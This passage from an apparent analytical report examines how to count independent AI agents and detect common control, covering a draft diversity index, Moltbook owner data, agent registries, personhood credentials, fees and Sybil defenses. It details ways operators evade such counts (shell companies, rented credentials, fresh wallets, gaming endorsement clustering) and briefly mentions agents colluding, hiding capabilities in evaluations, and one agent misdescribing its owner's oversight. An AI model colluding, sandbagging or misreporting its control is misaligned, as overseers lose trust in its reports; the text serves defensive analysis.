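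### Testing the definition of a locus

Suppose the bank runs its two agents in different countries. They now differ in five of the seven dimensions: model lineage, corpus, reinforcement history, jurisdiction and physical substrate. Even on identical hardware they would differ in four, which is still a majority. They can therefore pass as two loci, although one bank controls both and holds all the keys.

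Reilly's "only if" makes the majority a necessary condition, so a strict reader could still refuse to count the bank twice. But he gives no other condition that would rule out counting it twice, and he tells anyone checking a record to use this same rule to confirm that the loci are distinct.

The majority is also easier to reach than it looks because the dimensions tend to change together. Switching to another developer's model usually changes the lineage, the corpus and the reinforcement history, and renting a server abroad changes the jurisdiction and the physical substrate. An operator can therefore get five differences with two ordinary purchases.

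Requiring more differences would not solve the problem unless the rule became absurdly strict. There are 64 combinations of at least four differences out of seven, and in 22 of them the agents share a control authority. If the rule required six differences, one combination with a shared control authority would remain. Only requiring all seven would guarantee different controllers, but then two agents in the same country could never count as separate.

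The rule makes the opposite mistake with the shopkeepers. If they operate in the same country, their agents differ only in control authority and key custody, so the rule counts these two independent agents as one locus. This is a false merge. Counting the bank's two dependent agents as separate is a false split. If one shopkeeper moved to another cloud provider's hardware abroad, the shopkeepers' agents would differ in four dimensions and could count as two, although the move would not change who controls them.

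All this applies to a vote. If the purpose were resistance to a shared flaw, it would be correct to count the bank's agents separately and the shopkeepers' agents as one. The problem with a majority rule is that it treats the seven dimensions as interchangeable, so an irrelevant difference can offset a dependence that matters.

Ovezik and colleagues avoid this by examining each dimension separately. For each layer of a blockchain, such as hardware, software or governance, they identify the resource that matters, the parties who control it and the property at risk. Under their Minimum Decentralization Test, a blockchain fails if one legal person controls enough of any layer to violate such a property. The bank would fail a version of this test for agents on control, however many models it used.

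The choice of "legal person" as the unit still matters, because a parent company and its shell company count as two. Ovezik and colleagues point out that software from one large organisation may involve more people than software from a few independent developers, but fewer legal entities. An analyst worried about a lawsuit and one worried about a coding error could reasonably disagree about which software is more centralised.

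### Testing the indicators

Any error in counting loci carries over into the CCR. If one operator owned an entire market and divided it equally among five models, each from a different developer in a different country, the CCR could be 0.2 and the LD 5. Reilly's general definition of lineage also includes control authority, which would change the LD by mixing ownership into a count of model ancestry, but he leaves ownership out of his example of the dozens of vendors.

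Reilly also does not define norm(), the function in his index that is supposed to convert LD and DHL into numbers between 0 and 1. His sample record gives a CCR of 0.41, an LD of 3.2, a DHL of 210 days, an AR of 0.63, and weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The two terms that do not need norm() contribute 0.3 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.303. The other two could together contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so the index could be between 0.303 and 0.803.

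Nobody can recompute the record's figure of 0.58 from the draft, because Reilly requires publishers to disclose their weights but not their normalisation. Dividing LD by 10 and DHL by two years would give 0.46, while using 1 − 1/LD and dividing DHL by one year would give 0.62. Both choices are defensible. The record also lists only one proxy for the CCR, although Reilly requires two.

Shell participants could also inflate the AR, because it is a fraction of participants, not loci. If three of ten participants resist takeover, the AR is 0.3. If an operator then added 90 shells that resist every outsider's attempt, and reviewers failed to notice the common owner, the AR would rise to 0.93. With the sample weights, this increase alone would add 0.126 to the index.

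Reilly acknowledges that his conditions do not detect collusion, in which agents of different operators coordinate so that they act as one, and calls it an open problem. Ten separately owned trading agents with equal capability could fix prices together while their CCR stayed at 0.1.

The attestation records do not establish whether participants are independent either. Reilly tells inspectors to confirm that whoever vouches for a participant is independent of it, but this also requires a test of independence, and he gives none. Two companies with a secret common owner could vouch for each other.

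### What the draft gets right

Reilly argues that once plurality becomes a compliance goal, the easiest way to score well is to manufacture participants. He calls this "plurality theater" and lists three forms: shell participants, sibling deployments presented as independent, and reciprocal attestations between parties under common control. He regards it as a new version of the Sybil problem.

For this reason he refuses to set a target value for the index. If a regulator required 0.6, every operator below that value would have a reason to create shells until it reached it. Without a target, operators can still game the index, but they have less to gain from reaching any particular value.

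He also requires every record to expire, and the sample record is valid for six months. Independence can end without any visible change in the agents. If one shopkeeper buys the other's business, both agents might keep the same names, keys and models, but an attestation that was true last year would now be false.

Perhaps Reilly's most useful recommendation is that reviewers give more weight to adversarial tests than to documents. A deceptive operator can easily produce an organisation chart or a signed statement of independence, but will find it harder to fake the result when a reviewer tries to take over an agent, or when an agent leaves a service that it claims not to need.

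### What a passed test is worth

Even these tests are much more informative when they find dependence than when they don't. If disconnecting one company's server stops an agent that supposedly belongs to a competitor, the two companies' agents share something important. If the agent keeps running, they may still have the same owner, who bought two servers.

Reid and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in evaluations of what an unfamiliar agent can do. One example is enough to show that the agent has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability would require exhaustive testing of an agent that may be hiding it. Similarly, a test for independence can show that agents are dependent, but failing to find dependence does not prove that they are independent.

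A clean result is still some evidence of independence, and its strength depends on how often the test catches dependent pairs. Suppose that half of the pairs examined share an operator, and that a test detects 80% of those pairs without ever flagging an independent one. A pair that passes then has a 17% chance of sharing an operator, down from 50%. But if operators learn how the test works and it catches only 10% of dependent pairs, a pair that passes has a 47% chance, so passing is almost no evidence of independence. Anyone who reports a clean result should therefore also estimate how many dependent pairs the test would miss, including pairs whose operator is trying to evade it.

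Sasahara and colleagues compare a panel's disagreements with those expected from independent advisers of equal accuracy. A panel may disagree less than expected because its members are dependent, but also because the questions were easy or some members were more accurate than others. The gap is evidence of dependence only if it exceeds sampling error and remains after adjusting for question difficulty and differences in accuracy. They also point out that positive correlation between pairs of advisers does not by itself imply fewer split votes, so a panel that disagrees as much as expected may still be dependent.

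The dependence must also be the kind that matters for the purpose. Proof that the shopkeepers share a cloud provider is a reason to merge them in a count of backups, but not in a count of voters. When a test finds relevant dependence, the analyst can merge the agents and lower the count; otherwise the count stays the same. However many tests the agents pass, the count is still only an upper bound on the number of independent participants, provided that none of the merges was false.

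## Checking who operates each agent

The most direct way to stop one operator from counting as many is to find out who operates each agent. The social network Moltbook shows how hard this can be. On 31 January 2026, days after the site opened, the security company Wiz found an access key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Nothing restricted what the key could read, so it gave access to the entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so anyone could have added millions more agents with a simple loop.

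### What the ratio of 88 to 1 leaves out

The ratio of agents to owners is an average, and Wiz did not publish how the agents were distributed among owners. If every owner had about 88 agents, the effective number of owners would be about 17,000. If one owner had 1,483,001 agents and the others had one each, the average would be the same, but the effective number of owners would be 1.02.

Most of the 1.5 million agents were probably idle. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted 38,830 accounts that had posted and 18,285 that had commented by 8 February, after removing posts that appeared more than 1,000 times. Even if no account did both, these accounts make up less than 4% of the total.

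Many agents may also have had no owner record at all. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a program could register an agent with one request and no login, and a human verified it afterwards by email and a post on X. If most registrations never reached verification, the ratio is weak evidence of how many agents a typical owner ran.

One person could also have several owner records. Each record contained details such as an email address and an X handle, so someone with five X accounts might appear as five owners. But 17,000 could be too low, because the people who registered unclaimed agents might not appear in the table.

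While the database was open, it exposed every agent's access key. Anyone who copied a key could post as that agent, so even a correct owner record did not show who controlled the agent.

### Later measurements of Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected data up to 9 March and found 106,916 X handles linked to agents. Only eight handles had more than one agent. They concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms and no coordinated operators of multiple agents.

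An operator can open a new X account for each agent, so the finding that hardly anyone used the same handle twice does not show that the agents have different operators. Of the accounts, 71.1% had a default picture and no biography, and the median number of followers was zero. One would expect this if some operators had opened a new account for each agent, but the accounts could also belong to people who joined X just to try Moltbook, and a count of handles cannot distinguish between the two.

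These figures also don't show that the operators of large fleets had left since January, because Wiz divided all registered agents by the number of owners, while Zerhoudi and colleagues looked only at profiles with a linked handle.

Other researchers did find signs of common control. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments and posted almost all of theirs on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to one operator, which seems plausible. However, their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator unless the operator deliberately varied the prompts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) traces 7,179 spam posts on 31 January to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman,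 and says one operator probably ran both. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes clusters of puppet accounts that promoted cryptocurrency tokens, and suggests that a few operators ran them.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) has the latest data, which run to 15 June and cover about 182,000 agents. For 97% of them, the data include the X handle of whoever claimed the agent. In August, the team looked up 1,494 of these handles, all linked to agents with sustained activity. About one in seven (213) had stopped linking an agent to a person within months, because X had suspended the account or its owner had renamed or deleted it.

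Asking an agent who controls it is not enough, as one of Lai and colleagues' interviews with 11 owners shows. One owner's agent wrote that it could not reply to anyone without its owner's approval, but the owner said that no approval step existed and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

Meta bought Moltbook in March. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta's Vishal Shah describing it as a registry in which "agents are verified and tethered to human owners". *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers data up to 29 March, states that Moltbook did not verify whether agents were autonomous or human-operated. The tether shows only that someone with an X account claimed the agent, so the same person could have claimed several agents.

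### Recording an operator and limiting its agents

A platform can record who is responsible for each agent, or it can limit how many agents one party may enter. A record is enough to measure how concentrated the agents are among operators, but only if each operator always appears under the same name. A limit also depends on consistent names, since an operator with two names gets two quotas.

| Method | What it establishes | Limits agents per operator? | Main way round it |
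|---|---|---|---|
| Claim through a social-media account | Someone controls the account | Only if accounts are hard to obtain | More accounts |
| Verified legal entity | A registered company accepts responsibility | No, it records a company | Shell companies |
| Agent ID signed by a user | A known user created the agent | No, it records a user | More user accounts |
| On-chain registry | A wallet holds the entry | No, it records a wallet | More wallets |
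| Personhood credential | A distinct person stands behind the agent | Yes, if the platform sets a quota per person | Rented credentials |
| Fee or deposit | Someone paid | Only through the operator's budget | A larger budget |

When a company operates an agent, the platform asks for the company's registration number, looks it up in the official register, and confirms that the applicant may act for the company. The company then signs the agent's cryptographic key so that others can check the link between the company and the agent. Arbel and colleagues describe a similar process at banks. Before lending to a company, a bank checks that it exists and is in good standing, finds its managing members, and contacts them to confirm the applicant's authority.

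Checking company registration gives the platform somebody to hold responsible. It also lets the platform link a company's agents, because they all carry the same registration number. The check is a nuisance for honest hobbyists and sole traders, who may have no company to register. A dishonest operator can get a new number by forming another company.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of legal entity for AI agents, the "A-corp", with its own public registry. An agent has no managing member for a bank to telephone, so the bank would check the agent's signature against a key in the registry. This check, which they expect to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, would make it much easier to confirm that an A-corp exists and that the agent may act for it. It would not show whether the same person is behind two A-corps unless the registry also recorded who is behind each one.

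**Agent IDs.** The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 let others look up information about a single instance, but counting operators also requires a link from each instance to its user. *MAGIQ* (2026), a design for governing systems of many agents, includes this link in each agent's ID, which consists of the user's ID followed by a name that the user chooses. The user also signs the agent's key. If user u17 runs a buyer and a seller, their IDs are u17:buyer and u17:seller, so an analyst can see that the same user runs both.

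Software can do the signing, so the scheme takes honest users little effort, although it makes their agents' actions traceable to them. Registration does not limit how many agent names u17 can choose, but extra names do not affect a count of users. A second user ID for the same person would inflate that count, so the scheme depends on whoever checks the users.

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries of agents on a blockchain. An operator registers an agent by creating a token, which is held in a cryptocurrency wallet and can link to a file describing the agent. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, describes these registries as permissionless, meaning nobody has to approve a new entry.

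*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Most were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service.

Wallets are an unreliable guide to who operates each agent, because a platform can register thousands of agents that it does not operate, and one operator can use a new wallet for each agent. On Base, one account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to distinct addresses. The Gini coefficient of agents per wallet was 0.733 on Ethereum, 0.708 on Base and 0.133 on BNB Smart Chain, which means that agents were spread most evenly across wallets on BNB Smart Chain. However, two templates accounted for 85.2% of the agents there with a usable description. These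 agents might belong to thousands of customers of the same products or to a few operators with thousands of wallets, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from the registry alone.

An address proves little about who controls it. ERC-8004 stops an agent's registered owner from reviewing the agent, but it compares only addresses, so the owner can put a little money into a new wallet and post the review from there. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per address. The registry would then need to identify principals, either through attested identities or by tracing which wallets received their first funds from the same source. The next section covers this tracing along with other infrastructure evidence.

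The tokens are also transferable, so if an operator sells an agent, its identifier and past reviews stay the same while somebody else takes control. Other standards add stronger checks. *Toward Web 4.0* describes ERC-8126, which combines several layers of verification with a risk score from 0 to 100 and uses cryptographic proofs to keep the underlying data private. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents are final so far.

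### Credentials for distinct people

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, introduced the personhood credential, a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. The issuer, which could be a government or a private organisation, gives each person at most one. It must therefore check that every applicant is a person who has not already received one, for example by examining identity documents or comparing biometric data.

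When a credential holder registers an agent, their phone would send the platform a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential, along with a pseudonym specific to that platform. If the holder registers another agent there, the platform receives the same pseudonym, so it can limit how many agents each holder registers. Another platform receives a different pseudonym, so the two cannot combine their records to track the holder, even with the issuer's help.

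Unlike a registry, checking credentials can limit the number of agents per person. If the platform allows three, it has a basis for the limit *k* in the lower bound from the section on measures. But *k* is a limit per person, and an operator can be an organisation. A company that persuaded 500 employees to use their credentials could enter 1,500 agents and still follow the rule. A platform that accepts credentials from four issuers may also count one person as four, because each issuer prevents duplicates only among its own credentials.

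Honest users have to enrol, which may mean travelling to an office or submitting to a scan, and some have no suitable documents or phone. Moltbook's requirement of an X account is much easier to meet, but it is also a much weaker test because X was not designed to limit each person to one account.

Testing whether a participant is an AI does not help count operators. In early February, Moltbook introduced a CAPTCHA, an automated challenge, to verify that participants were AI agents. Even a perfect version would admit a thousand agents run by the same operator, because all of them are AI.

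### When a fee deters splitting

A platform can also charge for each identifier without asking who is behind it. A fee deters an operator from registering another identifier only if it exceeds what that identifier would earn.

Suppose a market divides $1,000 a month equally among its registered agents, and 100 operators have one agent each. Each operator receives $10. If one of them adds a second agent, it receives two shares out of 101, or $19.80, so the second agent earns it an extra $9.80. A monthly fee of $5 per agent would not remove the incentive to add agents. Each new agent earns the operator slightly less than the last, but if the other operators add none, its profit keeps rising until it has 42 agents. It would then receive $298 a month and pay $210 in fees, for a profit of $88 instead of the $5 it would make with one agent.

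A fee of $9.81 would make even the second agent unprofitable, but it would also take nearly all of the $10 that each honest operator receives, because the first agent earns about as much as the second.

Fees work much better if the first identifier is worth far more than the others. A shopkeeper who makes $500 a month by selling through the market would pay $10 to stay in it. A second identifier would bring in no new customers, only another $9.80 from the pool, so the shopkeeper would not pay $10 for one. The platform needs a fee higher than the value of an extra identifier but lower than the value of honest participation, and such a fee may not exist.

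Probably no fixed fee for ERC-8004 reviews would deter attackers without also deterring honest customers. Xiong and colleagues found that a single top rating, costing $0.0027, could lift the median agent on Base above a score of 90. The median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much. Charging more than $0.70 per review would make manipulating that agent's score unprofitable, even if the attacker could capture all of those payments. But hardly any honest customer would pay that much to review a service on which customers had spent $0.70 in total. Mean payments per agent were $16.74, so some agents would still be worth attacking. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend a cost that rises with the value at stake, such as a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose.

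In a vote, one more identifier may earn nothing by itself, so the fee has to make it unprofitable to buy enough identifiers to win. Suppose 100 honest agents oppose giving an operator a grant of $50,000. The operator needs 101 identifiers to outvote them, so the fee must be more than about $495 per identifier to remove the profit. With 1,000 honest agents, a fee of about $50 is enough. A large electorate is therefore easier to protect with a fee, as long as the fee does not drive honest members away.

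Fees favour rich operators even when they deter most splitting. If each identifier costs $100 and carries one vote, an operator with $1,000 can buy ten votes and one with $10,000 can buy 100. An honest operator who cannot spare $100 gets no vote.

A platform could make each operator's first identifier free and charge steeply for the second and third. This would be fairer, but like any quota, it works only if the platform can recognise a returning operator.

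A refundable deposit costs honest operators who have the money less than a fee of the same size, but it also deters attackers less. At 5% interest, locking up $100 for a year costs $5, so a deposit must be $200 to match an annual fee of $10. If the platform catches 10% of false identifiers in a year and keeps their deposits, the expected cost of a $200 deposit on a false identifier rises from $10 to about $30. The platform must also hold each deposit for as long as its identifier is valid. Otherwise, operators can use the same money again for the next identifier, much as Douceur's attacker uses one machine to pass a series of tests.

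A platform can reduce what an identifier earns instead of raising its price. *AgentValve* limits how much money honest agents put at risk with any region of a trust network. The limit depends on how much trust honest agents have extended to the region, so an operator cannot raise it by filling its own region with new identities.

### Rented credentials and shell companies

An operator who cannot forge a personhood credential may be able to rent one. If people rent theirs out for $20 a month, the operator pays $20 a month per identifier, as with a platform fee, but the money goes to the credential holders. As with a fee, renting is worthwhile if an extra identifier earns more than $20 a month, and rich operators can rent more of them.

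Issuers can make credentials hard to transfer by locking the key inside the holder's phone and requiring a fingerprint or face scan for each use. The holder then can't sell the key outright, but can still rent out the credential by keeping the phone and approving whatever the operator's agent wants to do. Frequent checks would make renting more expensive, but they would also annoy honest users, who employ agents largely to avoid approving everything themselves.

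Revocation gives credential holders a reason not to let operators use their credentials. Suppose access to a platform is worth $300 to a holder, and there is a 10% chance that the platform will discover that an operator is using the credential and ban the holder permanently. The holder should then want at least $30 to take the risk. A ban matters little to someone who never planned to use the platform, so operators would presumably look for holders among such people.

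An operator can get around checks on legal entities by using shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. With 20 shell companies, it can register 20 agents under 20 valid company numbers. Each company costs money to set up and maintain, but that cost may be small compared with what an agent can earn in a financial market.

The usual reply is to ask for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Since 2016, UK companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, or who controls them in some other way. If all 20 shell companies name the same person, the platform can count their agents as one.

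The operator can respond by paying other people to pose as the owners, which is similar to renting credentials, or by using companies in places with weaker rules. Four partners who each hold 25% would fall just short of the UK's shareholding threshold, although they might still meet the test of control. In the United States, the Treasury exempted domestic companies from its ownership reporting rule in March 2025. Official ownership records will therefore be much more informative for some countries than for others.

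Ownership records can also make separate operators look like one, because a shareholding is only indirect evidence of who operates the agents. An investor who holds 30% of two rival companies might appear as a beneficial owner of both, even though each company has its own managers and gives its agents its own goals.

### The privacy objection

All of these checks except fees and deposits require honest operators to identify themselves to somebody, and the records can leak. The database that revealed Moltbook's 17,000 owners also exposed about 35,000 email addresses, including those that owners had expected to stay private. Even the public part of a record can be used to find an owner. To invite owners to their study, Lai and colleagues started from 1,494 X handles, followed links in the profiles to personal websites, and found usable email addresses for the owners of 58 agents. They had ethical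 approval and kept the contact details separate from the survey answers, but someone who wanted to harass the owner of an agent with unpopular opinions could follow the same steps.

The European Union's Court of Justice took this objection seriously in 2022, when it struck down a rule that had opened beneficial-ownership registers to the general public. The court found that the rule interfered too much with private life and the protection of personal data. Authorities can still consult the registers, but a platform that wants to check its members may first have to show a legitimate interest.

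Personhood credentials are the best answer so far because they let a platform enforce a quota without learning anyone's name. But this anonymity also protects an operator who rents 500 credentials. The platform sees 500 valid pseudonyms and cannot ask the issuer whether the holders all work for the same company or receive payments from the same account. If the platform demands that information, honest users lose the anonymity that made the credential acceptable to them.

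## Finding common control from infrastructure and connections

An anonymous operator still has to rent servers, fund wallets and sign messages, and it may reuse the same accounts for several agents. Analysts can look for the traces this leaves. Shared infrastructure can be a clue that two agents have the same operator, and the clue is stronger when few other agents use that infrastructure. It can also be a weak point, because a failure would stop every agent that depends on it, even if their operators are unrelated. This risk is more serious when many agents share the infrastructure.

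### Weighing a clue by its rarity

Suppose one operator runs 100 of the 1,000 agents in a population, and each of the other 900 has its own operator. Both agents belong to the large operator in 4,950 of the 499,500 possible pairs, so a random pair has about a 1% chance of sharing an operator.

Suppose that two agents run on a cloud that hosts 30% of all agents, and that an operator always keeps its agents on one cloud. If the first agent is on this cloud, a second agent with the same operator must be there too, while an unrelated agent has a 30% chance of being there. The match therefore multiplies the odds of common control by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which raises the probability from 1% to only about 3%.

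A shared signing key or funding wallet is much stronger evidence. If only one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated agents shares a key or wallet, about 50 unrelated pairs will match, compared with the operator's 4,950 pairs, so about 99% of matching pairs will have a common operator.

The general rule is:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance that agents of one operator share it) ÷ (chance that unrelated agents share it)

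| Chance that unrelated agents share the clue | Probability of common control if one operator runs 100 of 1,000 agents | Same, if it runs 10 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No clue yet | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 47% |

With the smaller operator, a wallet match is about as likely to be a coincidence as a real link, because there are only 45 real pairs and about 50 coincidental ones. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how large the hidden fleets are to interpret a match. Comparing every pair in a large population also produces many more false links, a problem covered in the section on combining the tests.

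All these figures assume that agents of one operator always share the clue. Under that assumption, two agents with different wallets could not have the same operator, but an operator that is trying to hide can give its agents different wallets. Suppose instead that only 10% of the pairs of agents under one operator share a wallet. For the operator of 100 agents, a match still raises the probability of common control to 91%. The absence of a match lowers it only from 0.99% to 0.89%, so it is very weak evidence that two agents have different operators.

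Several clues are stronger evidence than one only if each adds information. Suppose the odds that two agents share a controller start at 1 to 100. The agents share a hosting company, a server region and a block of internet addresses, and each match has a 10% chance among unrelated agents. Treating the matches as independent multiplies the odds by 1,000 and gives a 91% probability of common control. But if every customer of that company gets the same region and address block, those two matches add no information, and the probability is only 9%.

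An analyst can also misjudge how rare a clue is by measuring it in the wrong group. If an operator runs 100 of the 1,000 agents in a population and funds them all from one wallet, that wallet looks common because it funds 10% of the population, although no unrelated agent uses it. Where possible, the analyst should measure how often a clue appears among agents known to have separate operators.

### Funding wallets on the agent registries

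Xiong and colleagues used funding wallets to look for common control among reviewers on the ERC-8004 registries. They traced which address first sent each reviewer the currency for transaction fees, and grouped B and C together if A first funded B and B first funded C. This rule flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

These percentages would be too high if some funders serve the public. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may both receive it from the exchange's wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but that would not exclude the ordinary accounts from which exchanges usually pay customers. If one exchange wallet had funded a fifth of all unrelated reviewers, sharing that wallet as a funder would raise the 1% probability in the example to only 5%.

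Common control is more plausible for the largest groups because their reviewers worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and tags. The evidence is weaker for a small group that shares only a funder, so a platform that applied the rule automatically could delete honest reviews along with fabricated ones. Such mistakes could do real damage, since 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum and 86.8% on Base had no valid reviews left after Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ones.

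Even a very rare match can have an innocent explanation. One contract belonging to the platform UniAgent holds the tokens of 1,243 agents on Base but, as with Nookplot's registrations, this does not show that UniAgent operates them all. Before merging such agents, an analyst should find out what service the shared address provides.

### Common points of failure

A cloud that hosts 30% of agents is almost useless for finding common control, but an outage there could stop 30% of the population. An analyst can map this kind of dependence in four steps:

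1. For each agent, list its host, its model provider and every tool service that it needs for its task, such as search or payments.
2. Find out what each of those services depends on in turn. A search tool may run on the same cloud as the agents that call it.
3. Check for substitutes. An agent that can switch to another model provider does not depend on the first, but the analyst should disconnect the first provider in a test to make sure that the switch works.
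4. For each provider, add up the shares of the agents that would stop if it failed.

The totals can exceed 100% because each agent depends on several providers, so the HHI is not suitable here. The most useful figures are probably the largest total and the smallest number of providers whose failure would stop half of the agents.

Suppose ten agents have ten different operators. Five run on cloud X and five on cloud Y, but all ten get paid through the same payment service, which runs on X. Counting only where the agents run gives X a share of 50%. Counting the payment service as well raises it to 100%, because no agent gets paid if X fails. The ten agents therefore offer no protection against an outage at X.

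An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 showed a dependence that a shallow inventory would miss. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large part of the web. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system. The file then exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software that routes customers' traffic. For about three hours, people had trouble reaching many websites, including ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models, so an inventory that stopped at the model provider would have treated the two services as independent.

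### Detecting fabricated accounts from their connections

An analyst can also study which agents interact with or endorse one another. The best-known methods come from research on human social networks. In 2006, Haifeng Yu and colleagues proposed SybilGuard for networks in which a link means that two people trust each other. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them together, but a link to an honest person requires that person's agreement. SybilGuard therefore assumes that the attacker has few attack edges, which are links between the attacker's accounts and honest people.

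To test a newcomer, an honest participant follows a path of random links through the network. The newcomer does the same, and the participant accepts the newcomer if the paths cross. Two long paths that start among honest people will almost certainly cross, because each soon ranges across the whole honest part of the network. A path that starts among fabricated accounts will usually stay there, because so few links connect those accounts to honest people.

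Each participant also decides in advance which link a path will leave by, based on the link it arrived by. Paths that cross the same attack edge in the same direction therefore follow the same route afterwards, which limits how many fabricated accounts are admitted. In a network of *n* honest people, SybilGuard admits up to roughly √*n* × log *n* fabricated accounts per attack edge. SybilLimit, which Yu and colleagues published in 2008, uses many shorter paths and reduces this to roughly log *n*. In their experiments on networks of a million people, it admitted about 200 times fewer than SybilGuard.

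Later studies found problems with the assumptions about both honest and fabricated accounts. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim found in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010) that random paths spread through real social networks much more slowly than these methods assume. Honest people may then fail to recognise one another unless the paths are longer, and longer paths are more likely to cross an attack edge.

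*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath et al., 2010) showed that these defenses essentially look for the community around a trusted starting point. A small honest community with few outside contacts, such as the speakers of a minority language, can therefore look like a group of fabricated accounts. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang et al., 2011) found that fabricated accounts on the Chinese social network Renren had befriended ordinary users and mixed in with them, rather than forming a separate group.

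The assumption that attack edges are scarce is even weaker for agents. A person needs time to win someone's trust, but an agent can contact thousands of others in an afternoon and do each of them a small favour. Honest agents that are designed to cooperate may well respond. *Toward Web 4.0* concludes that proofs of uniqueness based on social graphs do not transfer to agents. If each attack edge admits ten fabricated accounts, an attacker with five edges can add 50 accounts, and one with 2,000 edges can add 20,000.

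### Designs for networks of agents

Connections can still limit an attacker if they are hard to create. *AgentValve* limits losses by giving each link a capacity in money, the amount one agent is willing to risk on another. If honest agents have extended two links of $10 each to an attacker's identities, they can have at most $20 at risk with those identities at any time. In tests with up to 10,000 fabricated identities, the amount at risk stayed within such a limit.

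An attacker could also destroy trust between honest agents by buying from them and leaving false complaints, since each complaint uses up trust along the path of the payment. But it must first pay the honest sellers, and if no path has more than four links, each dollar it pays them can destroy at most three dollars' worth of that trust.

The design requires some agents known to be honest from the start. It limits losses without identifying who operates which agents, so it would help a buyer more than someone counting participants.

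*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes using connections for the count itself. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, runs a registry for agents. The method compares two participants' endorsers using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of endorsers they share divided by the number who endorsed at least one of them. Two participants with a coefficient above 0.8 go into the same cluster, whatever they claim about themselves. The planned rules require a population to have at least 101 qualified participants in at least four clusters, with no cluster holding more than 33% of the total weight.

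The threshold looks easy to evade. If two agents have ten endorsers each and share nine of them, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so they count as one. If they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, and they count as separate. An operator whose agents all have the same ten endorsers could therefore make one agent count as separate from the others by replacing two of its endorsers.

The method can also merge honest agents. Two competitors that serve the same ten customers may have identical endorsers. Clusters also grow by chaining, so if A overlaps enough with B, and B with C, all three merge even if the overlap between A and C is below the threshold.

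MolTrust also penalizes agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business, and it requires signatures from two different keys for each recorded interaction. An operator with two identities already holds both keys, so Kroehl's argument that a forger would have to steal keys applies only to forging a stranger's endorsement.

Nobody knows yet how well the clustering works against an attacker. Kroehl acknowledges that the registry has only dozens of agents and endorsements, and that its thresholds are rules of thumb that have not yet been tested by a large-scale attack.

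*Internet 3.0* simulates an attack on a ranking method called AgentRank-UC, which adapts PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages. The method models a visitor who follows calls from agent to agent with probability *α* and otherwise jumps to a random agent. An agent's usage rank, *x*, is its share of the visits. Its competence rank, *y*, comes from a similar walk in which successful, fast, cheap and safe calls carry more weight. The final score is proportional to *x*^*p* × *y*^(1−*p*), where *p* sets the importance of usage.

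The attack came from the clique of five to ten mutual callers described in the first section. The table shows the clique's share of total rank across three types of task.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of the total rank |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Competence only | 8–9% |

AgentRank-UC limited the clique's influence better than ranking by usage alone, but a ranking that ignored usage would have limited it more. If there were 100 agents, as in most of the paper's other experiments, the clique made up 5–10% of the population and received more than its proportional share.

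The clique was also a fairly easy test. Its members had mediocre abilities and were slower and riskier than average, so any measure of competence would lower their scores. The simulation generated the outcome of each call from the agents' true abilities, whereas in a real market callers would report the outcomes, and clique members could give one another perfect reports. The paper's mathematical limit on a clique's combined score assumes that collusion does not improve its measured competence. Neither a clique of skilled agents nor one whose members lie about results has been tested.

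The experiment also did not test what happens when an attacker keeps adding identities. AgentRank-UC guarantees newcomers some visibility through the random jumps, so a group's usage rank is at least (1 − *α*) times its share of those jumps. If *α* is 0.85, a common value for PageRank, and the jumps are spread evenly, an attacker with 900 of 1,000 identities gets at least 13.5% of the usage rank even if nobody calls those identities. Directing more of the jumps to verified agents would reduce this share but would require someone to verify the agents.

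### Airdrops and the lack of ground truth

Blockchain projects have a lot of practical experience finding common control, because airdrop farmers open many accounts to collect free tokens. Their methods combine infrastructure clues with connections between accounts. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) groups accounts that used an application similarly, then looks for regular token transfers within each group. It reports good results on data from Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between blockchains.

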